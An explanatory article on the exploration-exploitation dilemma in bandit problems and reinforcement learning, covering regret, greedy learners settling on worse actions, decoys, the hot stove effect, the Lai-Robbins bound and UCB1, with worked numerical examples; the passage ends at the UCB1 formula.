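# The exploration-exploitation dilemma, and why restricting exploration can make learned policies suboptimal

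## What is the exploration-exploitation dilemma, and what counts as an optimal policy?

Anyone who has to act and learn at the same time faces the exploration-exploitation dilemma. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best on present evidence, and exploration means taking another action to learn about it. A doctor choosing between two drugs for an illness faces this dilemma with every new patient. The drug with the better record is the natural choice, but the other may have had a few unlucky trials, and doctors can only find that out by prescribing it again. The dilemma also matters for safety, because a learner cannot observe how good an action is if it is not allowed to try it. Limiting exploration can therefore leave the learner with worse behaviour than it could have learned.

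In 1933 William R. Thompson posed an early formal version of the dilemma when he asked how to divide patients between two treatments while evidence about both was still coming in. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, dates the field from that paper. Robbins (1952) opened *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* by complaining that statisticians had mostly worked with experiments whose size and make-up were fixed beforehand, partly because people consulted a statistician, if at all, only after the experiment was over. He argued for a theory of experiments in which the observations so far determine what to sample next. The National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of Herbert Robbins, lists this work among the research areas he created in the 1950s.

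The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the same conflict in control theory in 1960. A controller that does not know the system it steers must both steer well now and make small test movements that worsen the steering slightly but improve it later. He called this dual control. James March, a scholar of organisations, brought the terms exploration and exploitation into management research in 1991, arguing that firms drift towards exploitation because its returns are quicker and more certain.

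### The bandit problem

An action is one of the options open to the learner, which may be a person, a firm or a program. A reward is a number that measures how well an action turned out. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation.

The simplest setting is the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), in which a gambler faces several machines that look alike but pay differently. The learner has a fixed set of actions and T rounds. Each action has its own average reward, which the learner does not know. In every round the learner picks one action and sees only that action's reward. In the basic version, the averages never change, whatever the learner does.

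The dilemma arises because the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose. Slivkins compares a news site, a shop and an investor. The site shows a visitor one headline and learns whether the visitor clicks on it, but learns nothing about the headlines it didn't show. A shop that makes a sale at one price also learns that the customer would have paid any lower price. An investor who buys one stock can look up that evening how every other stock moved, and so never has to buy a stock just to learn about it. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) similarly note that always taking the action that looks best is a sound method if every action's reward is revealed in each round, but can fail badly if only the chosen action's reward is revealed.

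In a basic bandit problem, the situation is the same in every round, so the best policy is to always take the action with the highest average reward. But the learner does not know which action that is.

### Regret

Total reward is a poor measure of how well a learner has coped, since some problems pay generously whatever one does. The usual measure is regret, the reward lost so far by comparison with always following the best policy. Write μ(a) for the average reward of action a, μ* for the highest of these averages, and a_t for the action taken in round t. Then

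$$R(T) = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu(a_t)\right]$$

where the symbol E stands for the average over all the luck involved, in the rewards and in any random choices the learner makes. The learner cannot work out its own regret while it plays, because it does not know μ*. Regret is a yardstick for someone who looks on from outside and knows the answer.

Every round counts towards regret. In the medical case, as Foster and Rakhlin point out, it reflects the treatment every patient received, including those treated before the doctor had made up their mind.

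How fast regret grows matters most. Linear regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, so the average loss per round, R(T)/T, never vanishes. Sublinear regret grows more slowly, so R(T)/T falls to zero as T increases and the learner's average reward approaches the best possible.

### A worked example

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions in each of 1,000 rounds. One action pays 1 with probability 0.5, the other pays 1 with probability 0.6, and otherwise they pay nothing. The learner tries each action n times, then takes whichever did better for all the remaining rounds. Researchers call this explore-then-commit. A company does this when it tests two versions of a web page for a week and then keeps the winner.

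With two actions, regret is the gap between their averages, here 0.1, times the expected number of rounds spent on the worse one. The trials put n rounds on the worse action for certain. After them come 1,000 − 2n rounds, and these go to the worse action only if it happened to win the trials. So

$$R = 0.1\,n + (1000-2n)\times 0.1\times P(\text{wrong choice})$$

Trial results vary, so the worse action can look better by chance. After n trials of each action, the better one leads by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7/√n. If we treat the lead as normally distributed, the worse action comes out ahead with probability Φ(−√n/7), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

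| Trials of each action (n) | Chance of a wrong choice | Regret from the trials | Expected regret afterwards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 1 | 32 | 33 |
| 50 | 16% | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| 100 | 8% | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| 200 | 2% | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 400 | 0.2% | 40 | under 0.1 | 40 |

Trying each action ten times loses almost no reward, but leaves the learner with the wrong action one time in three. Trying each 400 times makes the choice nearly certain to be right, but uses 800 of the 1,000 rounds, half of them on the worse action. That loses about 40, not much less than the average loss of 50 from choosing an action by coin toss at the start and keeping it. The total loss is lowest, at about 16, with close to 100 trials of each action.

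The best number of trials depends on the gap, which the learner does not know. If the better action gave a reward with probability 0.9 instead of 0.6, about 15 trials of each action would be best, for a regret of roughly 8, and a learner that stuck to 100 would have a regret of 40. Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, studied the same two-action problem with normally distributed rewards. When the gap is known, they derive the best n exactly. When it is unknown, no number of trials chosen in advance keeps regret growing only logarithmically with T, as better methods do.

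A weaker guarantee still holds when n depends only on the number of rounds, T. Slivkins sets n at about T to the power 2/3, with a small logarithmic correction, and shows that for any gap, regret then grows no faster than roughly T to the power 2/3, which is sublinear. Methods that adjust their exploration as results arrive do better.

### When actions change the situation

In many problems, an action affects both the immediate reward and the situations that follow. For example, a drug that relieves a patient today may leave the patient weaker next month, when the doctor has to choose another treatment. The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the possible situations), a set of actions, the probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and the reward for each action in each state. "Markov" refers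 to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner can find a good policy in such a process by trying things out. Foster and Rakhlin note that a process with a single state and a single step is a bandit problem.

Since rewards now arrive over a sequence of steps, the objective must specify how much later rewards count. The usual method is to multiply a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a smaller γ gives more weight to immediate reward. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) explains that a learner with discount factor γ behaves as if, at every step, there were a 1 − γ chance that all reward ends for good. With γ = 0.9, that chance is one in ten, and a reward of 1 at every step is worth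 10 in total.

The choice of the discount factor γ can change which policy is best, even for an agent that already knows its environment fully. Suppose an agent in one room can stay there for a reward of 0.5 per step, or walk to a second room, which gives no reward for the first step and 1 for every step after that. Staying is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) and walking is worth γ/(1 − γ), so walking is better when γ is above 0.5 and staying is better when it is below.

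A learner that knows all the probabilities and rewards does not need to explore. It can compute the best policy by working backwards from the last step. Foster and Rakhlin give the classical proof that a single policy is best from every state, so "the best policy" is well defined. The dilemma arises when the probabilities or rewards are unknown. It is harder here than in a bandit problem, where any action is available in any round, because the learner may have to take a particular sequence of actions, each unrewarding in itself, to reach the state it needs to learn about.

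### Three standards of optimality

Writers on the subject call a learner optimal in several senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from mixing them up.

One standard is that the final policy, the one a learner settles on once it has stopped changing its behaviour, should be the best policy, regardless of what the learner lost along the way. Foster and Rakhlin mention a version of this as an alternative to regret, in which the learner explores for T rounds and is then judged by how far its final policy falls short of the best.

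Sublinear regret is a different requirement because it also includes the losses during learning, and their average per round must approach zero.

The third standard is the usual one in economics and Bayesian statistics, where a learner starts with probabilities for the rewards each action might give and revises them as results come in. The learner meets this standard if no other policy would have a higher expected discounted reward according to those beliefs, even if the beliefs are wrong.

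A learner can end with the right policy and still have linear regret. If the learner in the worked example spends a quarter of all T rounds on each of the two actions before it commits, its chance of a wrong choice shrinks to zero as T grows. But the trials of the worse action alone lose an average of 0.025 reward per round over the whole run, however long the run is. The table shows the same effect on a small scale, where 400 trials of each action almost guarantee the right final choice but lose more reward than 10 trials of each.

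A learner can also have sublinear regret without ever settling on one action. Slivkins describes a learner that usually takes the best-looking action but, in round t, picks at random with a probability that shrinks roughly like one over the cube root of t. Its regret is sublinear, but it never stops making random picks, so it keeps returning to the worse action and, strictly speaking, never has a final policy. In a bandit problem, sublinear regret does rule out any fixed chance of settling on a worse action, because the learner would then lose a fixed amount per round and its regret would be linear. This guarantee is weak over a limited number of rounds. If two actions have average rewards of 0.500 and 0.501, taking the worse one for all 1,000 rounds gives a total regret of 1.

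The sharpest conflict is between the learner's beliefs and the other two standards. Suppose the learner knows that action A gives a reward of 0.5 every round, but has never tried action B. It believes there is a 20% chance that B gives 1 every round and an 80% chance that B gives nothing, and a single trial would show which is true. Let the discount factor be 0.5, as if the game had an even chance of ending after each round. Always choosing A is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1. Trying B once and then always choosing the better action has an expected value of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. The first term covers the case where B is better, and the second covers the case where the learner gets nothing in the first round and then returns to A. Since 0.8 is less than 1, the learner should never try B, given its beliefs.

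If B is the action that pays 1, this learner has the wrong final policy and loses 0.5 in every round, even though its choice was optimal given its beliefs and discount factor. Another learner with the same beliefs who tries B anyway ends up with the better action in either case and never loses more than 0.5 in total. It meets the final-policy standard and has sublinear regret, but under its beliefs, trying B lowered its expected discounted reward by a fifth. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying B has the higher expected discounted reward, 5.6 against 5 for never trying it, so one trial of B satisfies all three standards. The two choices have equal expected discounted reward at a discount factor of 0.75.

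## Why can a learner that only exploits settle on a worse action for good?

A greedy learner always takes the action that looks best and never explores on purpose, so it can settle on a worse action for good even after trying every action.

A learner that only exploits gets new results only for the actions it chooses, so it tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates. When a poor action has a lucky start, the learner keeps choosing it, and further results bring the estimate down toward the true average. When a good action has an unlucky start, the learner stops choosing it, and its estimate stays too low permanently because no new results come in.

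### One unlucky trial

Suppose a greedy learner tries each of the same two actions once, where one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better action pays nothing and the worse one pays 1. The learner's estimates are then 0 for the better action and 1 for the worse one, so it chooses the worse one. As it repeats that action, the average reward will approach 0.5, but it can never reach 0 because it includes one success. The learner therefore never returns to the better action, whose estimate stays at 0.

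In these runs the learner loses 0.1 per round on average. Across all runs, expected regret is at least 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 per round forever, so total regret grows linearly. It comes to about 20 over 1,000 rounds and 20,000 over a million. A learner that tries each action 100 times before committing loses only 16 over 1,000 rounds.

The true figure is higher because the learner can also get stuck in other ways. With probability 0.2, neither first trial gives a reward. The learner then picks between the two actions at random until one gives a reward, and stays with that one for good. The worse action is rewarded first in about 45% of these cases, which raises the chance of a permanent mistake to about 29%, before counting the runs in which both first trials gave a reward of 1.

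The learner corrects some underestimates. Suppose early bad luck leaves the better action with an average of 0.55. The learner turns to the worse action, whose average settles near 0.5. Once that average falls below 0.55, the learner switches back to the better action. An underestimate is permanent only if the worse action's running average never falls below it.

A wide gap between the actions' average rewards makes permanent mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out. Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the example of two actions that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0.1. The greedy learner gets stuck on the worse action with probability at least 0.01, and then loses an average of 0.8 per round. With probability 0.81, it loses nothing after trying each action once. Its expected regret grows linearly with the number of rounds, but someone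 who watched ten runs would probably see nothing wrong.

Researchers call this outcome incomplete learning. The learner settles on an action for good without having learned which action is best.

Starting with more data protects a greedy learner much better against large losses per round than against small ones. If the learner begins with N₀ trials of each action, the simplest failure is that all N₀ trials of the better action give no reward, which has a probability of about one in 10,000 for ten trials. But milder bad luck is enough. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) proved in *Bandit Social Learning* that if the gap between the actions' average rewards is smaller than about 1/√N₀, and neither average is close to 0 or 1, the greedy learner never takes the better action again with a probability of at least a constant times 1/√N₀. Four times as much data only halves this lower limit.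 For a larger gap Δ, the limit also contains a factor that shrinks exponentially in N₀Δ². With a gap of 0.1, that factor starts to matter at around 100 trials of each action.

### Decoys

The results of one action often reveal something about the other, unlike in the example so far. If a greedy learner knows that the two averages add up to 1.1, then as the worse action's observed average settles near 0.5, it can infer that the other average is near 0.6 and switch.

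Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out exactly when such knowledge keeps a greedy learner from settling on a worse action for good. In their model, the learner has a finite list of candidate reward functions, one of which is true. Each candidate assigns an average reward to every action. Rewards vary around the true average with a standard deviation of 1. After some starting data, the learner finds in every round the candidate that fits all the rewards so far with the smallest squared error, and takes the best action under that candidate.

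A decoy is a false candidate that the learner's own experience can never expose. Write f* for the true reward function and a* for its best action. A candidate f_dec with best action a_dec is a decoy if

$$f_{dec}(a_{dec}) = f^*(a_{dec}) < f^*(a^*)$$

A learner that believes the decoy takes action a_dec. The average reward of a_dec is exactly what the decoy predicts, so the decoy is wrong only about actions the learner is not taking. A problem is self-identifiable if it has no decoy. The true average reward of any worse action, together with the list, is then enough to show that the action is worse.

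Suppose action A has an average reward of 0.6 and action B has an average reward of 0.5, and the learner considers one candidate besides the true one. If that candidate predicts 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, it is a decoy. B is the best action under it and its prediction for B is correct, so a learner that believes it will keep taking B and never correct its estimate of A. If the candidate instead predicts 0.4 for A and 0.7 for B, it is not a decoy, because a learner that believes it will take B, see an average near 0.5 instead of the expected 0.7, and switch to A.

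The theorem has two halves. If the problem is self-identifiable, then for any starting data, the greedy learner's expected regret after t rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)] \le T_0 + \left(\frac{K}{\Gamma(f^*)}\right)^2 \cdot O(\log t)$$

where T₀ is the number of starting rounds, K is the number of actions, and O(log t) means at most a constant times log t. The quantity Γ(f*) is the smallest non-zero difference between the true average of any action and the average that another candidate gives it. Regret is therefore sublinear, though the factor in front can be very large if some candidates are hard to tell apart.

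If the problem has a decoy and the learner starts with one trial of each action, then with some probability p_dec above zero it takes a_dec in every round after the start. So

$$\mathbb{E}[R(t)] \ge (t - T_0)\cdot p_{dec}\cdot \left(f^*(a^*) - f^*(a_{dec})\right), \qquad p_{dec} \ge e^{-O(K/\Gamma^2(f_{dec}))}$$

and regret is linear.

The proof of the first half considers one worse action. Once the learner has taken it about K/Γ² times, up to a logarithmic factor, the action's observed average is very probably within Γ/2 of its true average. Any candidate that gives this action a different average is off by at least Γ, and over that many trials its squared error exceeds that of the true function. The best-fitting candidate must therefore give this action its true average. Since the problem has no decoy, no candidate that does so ranks the action first, and the learner stops taking it.

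For the second half, Slivkins and colleagues combine two events. The first is that, in the starting data, the single reward observed for each action other than a_dec is within Γ/2 of the decoy's prediction, where Γ is now measured from the decoy. The second is that the running average reward of a_dec stays within Γ/2 of its true value in all later rounds. Each event has positive probability, and the two are independent because they concern different actions, so both occur with positive probability. When they do, the decoy fits the data best in every round, so the learner always takes a_dec.

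In this theorem, "fails" means only that regret is linear for some starting data, here one trial of each action, because the learner has some probability of getting stuck. That probability may be tiny, so the theorem establishes whether a greedy learner can get stuck for good but gives little idea of how often it will. In the example with the decoy, K is 2 and Γ is 0.2, so K/Γ² is 50. Even with a constant of 1 in the exponent, the guaranteed probability is only about 2 in 10²², while the actual probability is about 46%. Both candidates agree about B, so the learner's choice depends entirely on its single trial of A, and it believes the decoy whenever that trial comes out below 0.5.

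The greedy learner succeeds in a narrow set of problems, where deliberate exploration is unnecessary. In a self-identifiable problem, any method has sublinear regret as long as it stops taking an action once it knows the action's average reward and knows that the action is worse.

Slivkins and colleagues also find decoys in almost every case of several standard bandit problems. One is the linear bandit, in which an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its features and the learner does not know the weights. Suppose there are two features, each set to +1 or −1, with true weights of 0.5 and 0.1. The best action is (+1, +1), with an average reward of 0.6, while (+1, −1) has an average reward of 0.4. Weights of 0.3 and −0.1 are a decoy because they would also give (+1, −1) an average reward of 0.4 but would make it the best action. A shop that knows only that similar prices earn similar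 profits faces the same problem, because for almost any price it charges, some possible profit curve peaks at that price.

### When variety does the exploring

Many learners see information about each case, called the context, before they choose an action. A doctor, for example, sees a patient's age and test results. The best action may depend on the context. Varied contexts can make a greedy learner succeed, because the action that looks best changes from one case to the next.

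For example, a shopkeeper might sell two products to two equally common kinds of customer. Each product pleases one kind exactly as much as it displeases the other, and the shopkeeper knows this but does not know the amounts. Product 1 is worth 0.3 to the first kind of customer and −0.3 to the second. Product 2 is worth −0.1 to the first and 0.1 to the second. After some bad luck, the shopkeeper believes that product 1 is worth −0.2 to the first kind and offers them product 2 instead. This belief implies that product 1 is worth 0.2 to the second kind, so the shopkeeper offers it to them, and they dislike it. As these results come in, the estimate for the first kind climbs to 0.3, and the shopkeeper offers them product 1. The shopkeeper corrected the mistake without experimenting because each product always looked best for one kind of customer, so results on both products kept arriving.

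Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, proved a general version for two actions. Each context is a vector X of numbers, and the average reward of an action is a weighted sum of these numbers, with separate unknown weights for each action. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires that for some positive λ₀ and every direction u,

$$\lambda_{min}\left(\mathbb{E}\left[XX^\top \mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\right]\right) \ge \lambda_0$$

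The symbol λ_min stands for the smallest eigenvalue, which is zero if the contexts lack variation in some direction. The condition requires that when any flat boundary through the origin divides the contexts in two, those on each side still vary in every direction. Whatever the learner currently believes, it divides the contexts between the two actions along such a boundary. So each action is chosen in at least a share λ₀/x_max² of cases, where x_max is the greatest length of a context vector, and those cases are varied enough to estimate all the weights. Under standard further assumptions, the greedy learner's regret then grows only as log T, and no method can improve on this in this setting by more than a constant factor.

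The condition is strict. Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* that it implies every linear policy, including the best one, picks each action in a fixed share of cases. This excludes the common situation where one drug is better for every patient.

Kannan and colleagues use weaker assumptions. They let an adversary choose the contexts in each round, then add a little random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in them. If all actions share the same unknown weights, a trial of any action improves the estimates for all of them, and a greedy learner needs no starting data. With d numbers in each context, its regret is at most about √(Td)/σ², leaving out logarithmic factors, so halving the noise makes the guarantee four times worse. If each action has its own weights, an action with a bad enough estimate may never look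 best for any context, even with the noise. The learner then needs some starting data on each action, though the amount does not grow with T. Without enough of it, regret is linear with a constant probability in some simple problems.

So variety is useful only if results from one case carry over to others. The same holds for decoys. Slivkins and colleagues show that sufficiently varied contexts remove all decoys when rewards are linear in the context. If the learner knows only that similar contexts have similar rewards, decoys are common however varied the contexts are, because the learner can infer little about one patient from a trial on a very different one.

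The favourable case may be common in practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a test on 524 public datasets in which a greedy learner beat a wide range of exploring methods on more than 400. They also propose a method called Greedy-First, because a decision-maker usually can't check covariate diversity beforehand. It starts greedy, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and begins to explore only if the test fails.

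A very large number of near-best actions also helps. One good action can easily have an unlucky start, but many good actions are unlikely to have one together. If ten actions each pay with probability 0.6, the chance that all ten pay nothing on the first trial is about one in 10,000. Jedor and colleagues turn this into a bound for K actions with average rewards between 0 and 1. For any ε above zero, the greedy learner's regret satisfies

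$$R_T \le T e^{-N_\varepsilon \varepsilon^2/2} + 3\varepsilon T + \frac{6K}{\varepsilon} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\Delta_k$$

where N_ε is the number of actions within ε of the best and Δ_k is the shortfall of action k. The first term covers the case where all the near-best actions mislead the learner, and it shrinks exponentially as their number grows. The second is the price of accepting an action that is only nearly the best. With a handful of near-best actions the bound is useless, because the first two terms cannot both be small.

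If there are infinitely many actions, with averages spread evenly between 0 and 1, a greedy learner can restrict itself to a random subset whose size grows a little faster than T^(3/5), where T is the number of rounds. Its regret then grows roughly as T^(4/5), which is sublinear, though other methods' regret grows more slowly. In short runs the greedy learner can do better than exploring methods, because it can find a good action while they are still in their first trials.

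### The hot stove effect

A learner that only repeats what has worked drops an option after a bad start, so it never collects the results that would correct its low estimate. Options with variable results are more likely to start badly than steady ones. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a hot stove again, but will not jump on a cold one either. The paper shows that repeating what has worked is enough to produce the caution and resistance to change that observers often attribute to the character of people or the culture of organisations.

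They also found that the bias weakens when people adapt slowly, imprecisely or with a poor memory, because these people keep trying options that have disappointed them. The drawback is that they also keep choosing options that really are bad.

A milder version of the effect occurs when learners try an option less after a poor start but don't abandon it. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which an option's results vary around a true average of zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner sees two results, then takes ten more if their average is positive and only one more if it is negative. The expected average of everything the learner has seen is then −0.141, and the average is below zero in 58.7% of cases.

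If the first average is +1, ten more results follow, and the expected final average is 2/12, or about 0.17. If it is −1, only one more result follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. The learner therefore ends up too pessimistic even though it only computes plain averages. Learners that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule are right on average over many options, but when rewards and beliefs are normally distributed, most of them end up with estimates below the average they started with. Denrell notes that the bias fades as results accumulate. A learner that tries an option less often is slow to correct a bad impression of it, but a greedy learner that has dropped the option never does, because it gets no more results from it.

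Laboratory evidence that people behave this way is mixed. Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, had 42 students in Kyoto choose between two unmarked buttons 400 times in each of three problems. After each choice, they saw only the points from the button they had pressed. The problems came from earlier experiments by Greg Barron and Ido Erev, with 48 people in each.

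| Better button | Other button | Better button chosen, earlier experiments | Better button chosen, Fujikawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points with probability 0.8 | always 3 points | 63% | 48% |
| 4 points with probability 0.2 | 3 points with probability 0.25 | 51% | 55% |
| 32 points with probability 0.1 | always 3 points | 28% | 22% |

The hot stove effect could explain why people did badly on the third problem, but so could a reliance on small samples of their experience. Someone who goes by the last few presses will usually not remember a win of 32 points, and will prefer the certain 3 even if they have never stopped trying both buttons. Both explanations predict the same preference, so this problem can't distinguish them.

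The two tendencies predict different choices in the first problem, where the rare result is the bad one, a zero in one press out of five. People who rely on a few recent results will mostly remember 4s and favour the better button, while people who avoid whatever has just hurt them will favour the certain 3. Barron and Erev's 63% suggested that people rely on small samples. Fujikawa reads the lower figure of 48% as evidence that the two tendencies are about equally strong and cancel out.

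That reading rests on a comparison between two groups of people in different experiments, and the average obscures large differences among the students. Eight of the 42 students pressed the better button fewer than 20 times in 400, and three of those pressed it exactly once. Five others pressed it more than 360 times. Greedy learners would split similarly, though more unevenly. A greedy learner stays with the better button only while at least three-quarters of its presses of that button have paid off, and the chance of that lasting forever is 25%. The students did better than this, so most must have explored to some extent.

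A cleaner test is to show people what the other option would have paid, which removes the hot stove effect because they can learn about an option without choosing it. *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* reports such an experiment, in which the options changed over time. Without this information, people later chose the better option 44% of the time when the option they had been neglecting became better, against 67% when the change ran the other way. With it, the figures were 52% and 64%. The difference shrank from 23 points to 12, so missing information probably explains only part of why people are slow to return to an option.

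Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, found a clearer effect in a task with more structure. They asked 101 people online to play a beekeeper who met 16 varieties of cartoon bee, which differed in four features such as stripes or spots. Only two of the features mattered. Bees with one combination of them were dangerous, and the other three quarters were friendly. Harvesting honey from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, harvesting from a dangerous one cost 10 cents, and avoiding a hive earned nothing. One group learned about a hive only if they harvested from it. The other group also learned what they would have earned from the hives they avoided.

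After 64 rounds, everyone took a surprise test without feedback. The group with full information chose correctly 81.5% of the time, and the group that learned only from its own harvests did so 71.5% of the time. The second group had more often settled on a rule that used only one feature. Bees with that feature lose a person 4 cents per harvest on average, because half of them are dangerous, so avoiding them all seems sensible. The person then never discovers that a second feature tells the friendly ones apart. The one-feature rule is right for 12 of the 16 varieties, or 75%, which is close to the group's score.

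The people in this group did explore, and in the early rounds they harvested more than the others, but they still developed the bias. Rich and Gureckis also simulated the task with a standard model of how people learn categories. When the simulated learners received the same amount of feedback on randomly selected hives, the bias disappeared. The bias came from letting the learners' own choices determine which hives they learned about. Still, the two groups of people did not differ significantly in the money they earned, and Rich and Gureckis note that the original effect, with a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

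### When each person relies on those who came before

A group can get stuck on a worse action even if no member faces the choice twice. In the model of Banihashem and colleagues, customers arrive one at a time, read every earlier review of two products, buy the one that looks better and leave a review. Each customer acts sensibly, because they would bear any loss from trying the doubtful product, while later customers would get the benefit. Together they behave as one greedy learner, so they can abandon the better product for good, with the probabilities given above. This can happen even though customers see all the earlier reviews, whereas in classic models of herding people see what others chose but not what they knew.

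The problem generally persists even when each person makes several choices and so has a reason to experiment for their own benefit, as Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) show in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*. Each person in their model makes m choices in a row, knows all earlier results, and plans those choices optimally. People may skip a round, and each actual trial carries a small penalty. For any fixed m of at least 2, there is a positive probability that the group tries the better action only a limited number of times and then never again. Regret averaged over the possible problems therefore grows linearly. The result holds whether people care about the sum of their rewards, the best one or the worst one.

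A person with a limited number of choices starts with an action that looks worse only if a run of good results could make it look best while they still have choices left. Suppose each person makes three choices between two products, and people at first considered every success rate equally likely. The record shows that one product works about 60% of the time. The other has worked in 2 of 10 trials, so its estimated success rate is 3/12, or 25%. Two more successes would raise that to only 5/14, or 36%. No one with three choices would start with it, so its record never changes, even if its true rate is 80%.

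The proven lower bound on the probability of this failure shrinks exponentially as m grows, but Banihashem and colleagues leave open how fast the actual probability falls. The group does learn if trials cost nothing, nobody can skip a round, and people care only about their best result. Anyone whose first choice succeeds then has nothing more to gain and may as well pick at random, which keeps information coming in on both actions.

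Optimists can do the same job on purpose or by temperament. In the 2023 model, Banihashem and colleagues also let customers judge each product by any value within a margin of √(η/n) around its average after n reviews. The number η sets how far from the average people may stray. For any fixed η the group still gets stuck with positive probability, and pessimists, who use the bottom of the range, do no better than people who go by the plain average. But if a share q of the customers are optimists who use the top of the range, regret over T customers is at most of the order of

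$$T e^{-\Omega(\eta)} + \frac{\eta}{q}$$

where Ω(η) means at least a constant times η. The share of optimists affects only the second term, which does not grow with T. If one customer in ten is an optimist, that term is ten times larger than if everyone is, and the loss per customer in the long run has the same bound. The others can simply read the optimists' reviews.

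## How much exploration does a learner need to reach the best policy?

In a bandit problem whose average rewards never change, a learner reaches the best policy if it tries every action infinitely often, so that each estimate converges to the true average, and the share of exploratory choices falls to zero. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, call this "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration".

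A greedy learner can get stuck on the worse action because it does not keep trying every action. A learner that explores at a constant rate never stops trying the worse one. Suppose the two actions give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6. An ε-greedy learner makes a share ε of its choices at random, here 10%, and otherwise takes the action with the better record. It soon learns which action is better, but half of its random choices, or 5% of all rounds, still go to the worse one. It therefore loses an average of 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 per round, or 5,000 over a million rounds. The greedy learner's expected loss per round is at least four times as large, but regret grows linearly with the number of rounds in both cases.

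The two conditions are compatible because exploration can become steadily rarer and still add up to an unlimited number of trials. If the learner explores in round t with probability 1/t, it makes on average about 7 random choices in the first 1,000 rounds and 14 in the first million, and the total grows without limit. If the probability is 1/t², the expected total never exceeds 1.65. The learner eventually makes its last random choice, after which it is greedy and can get stuck.

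Meeting both conditions does not guarantee low regret. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) prove in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* that regret grows only as ln T if the probability of choosing at random in round t is cK/(d²t). Here K is the number of actions, d is at most the smallest gap between the best action and any other, and c is a constant of about 5 or more. For the pair above, with c = 5, this probability is 1,000/t. The learner therefore chooses entirely at random for the first 1,000 rounds and makes about 7,900 random choices in the first million, which add about 395 to its regret. To set the probability, the learner must already know roughly how large the gap is.

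Both conditions also assume that each action's average reward stays the same. A learner that has almost stopped exploring is slow to notice that another action has become better, and a constant share of random choices doesn't solve this. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that if the best action can change even once in T rounds, the worst-case regret of ε-greedy is at least T/8, whatever ε is. After a long run of good results, the original best action keeps the best record long after another action has become better. More exploration shortens this delay but loses more reward before the change.

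### The Lai-Robbins bound

In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved a lower limit on how often a good learner must try a worse action. If N_a(T) is the number of trials of a worse action a in T rounds, and rewards are 0 or 1, then for large T

$$\mathbb{E}[N_a(T)] \ge \frac{\ln T}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_a,\mu^*)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p,q) = p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence one trial of action a gives, on average, against the possibility that the action's true average reward is as high as μ*.

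For average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6, the KL divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204. The learner needs about 49 ln T trials of the worse action, or 677 in a million rounds, and its regret is about 4.9 ln T, or 68. If the averages are 0.1 and 0.9, about 8 trials in a million rounds are enough. If they are 0.500 and 0.501, the formula gives 500,000 ln T, which is more than T itself until T reaches about eight million.

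The logarithm comes from limiting the expected loss from giving up on an action too early. Suppose the learner gives up on an action after n trials. If the action were actually slightly better than the other, results this discouraging would still occur with a probability of roughly e^(−n·KL), and the learner would then lose reward in nearly all T rounds. The expected loss is therefore proportional to T·e^(−n·KL). To keep it from growing with T, n must be at least about (ln T)/KL.

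The bound applies only to learners that do reasonably well on every problem. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Multi-armed Bandits Problems with Kullback-Leibler Divergences* (2011) calls such strategies consistent, meaning that the number of times they try worse actions grows more slowly than any positive power of T, whatever the actions' average rewards. Without this condition, a learner that always took the same action would beat the bound whenever that action was the best.

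The bound can also be misleading for small T. Over 1,000 rounds, 4.9 ln T is 34, but the learner that committed after 100 trials of each action lost about half that. Over a million rounds, the same learner would lose about 8,000 on average, because it has an 8% chance of committing to the wrong action.

### UCB1

Auer and colleagues propose a rule called UCB1 that does not need to know the gap. It assumes only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The learner tries each action once, then gives every action a score before each round and takes the action with the highest score:

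$$\text{score}(a) = \hat\mu(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_a}}$$

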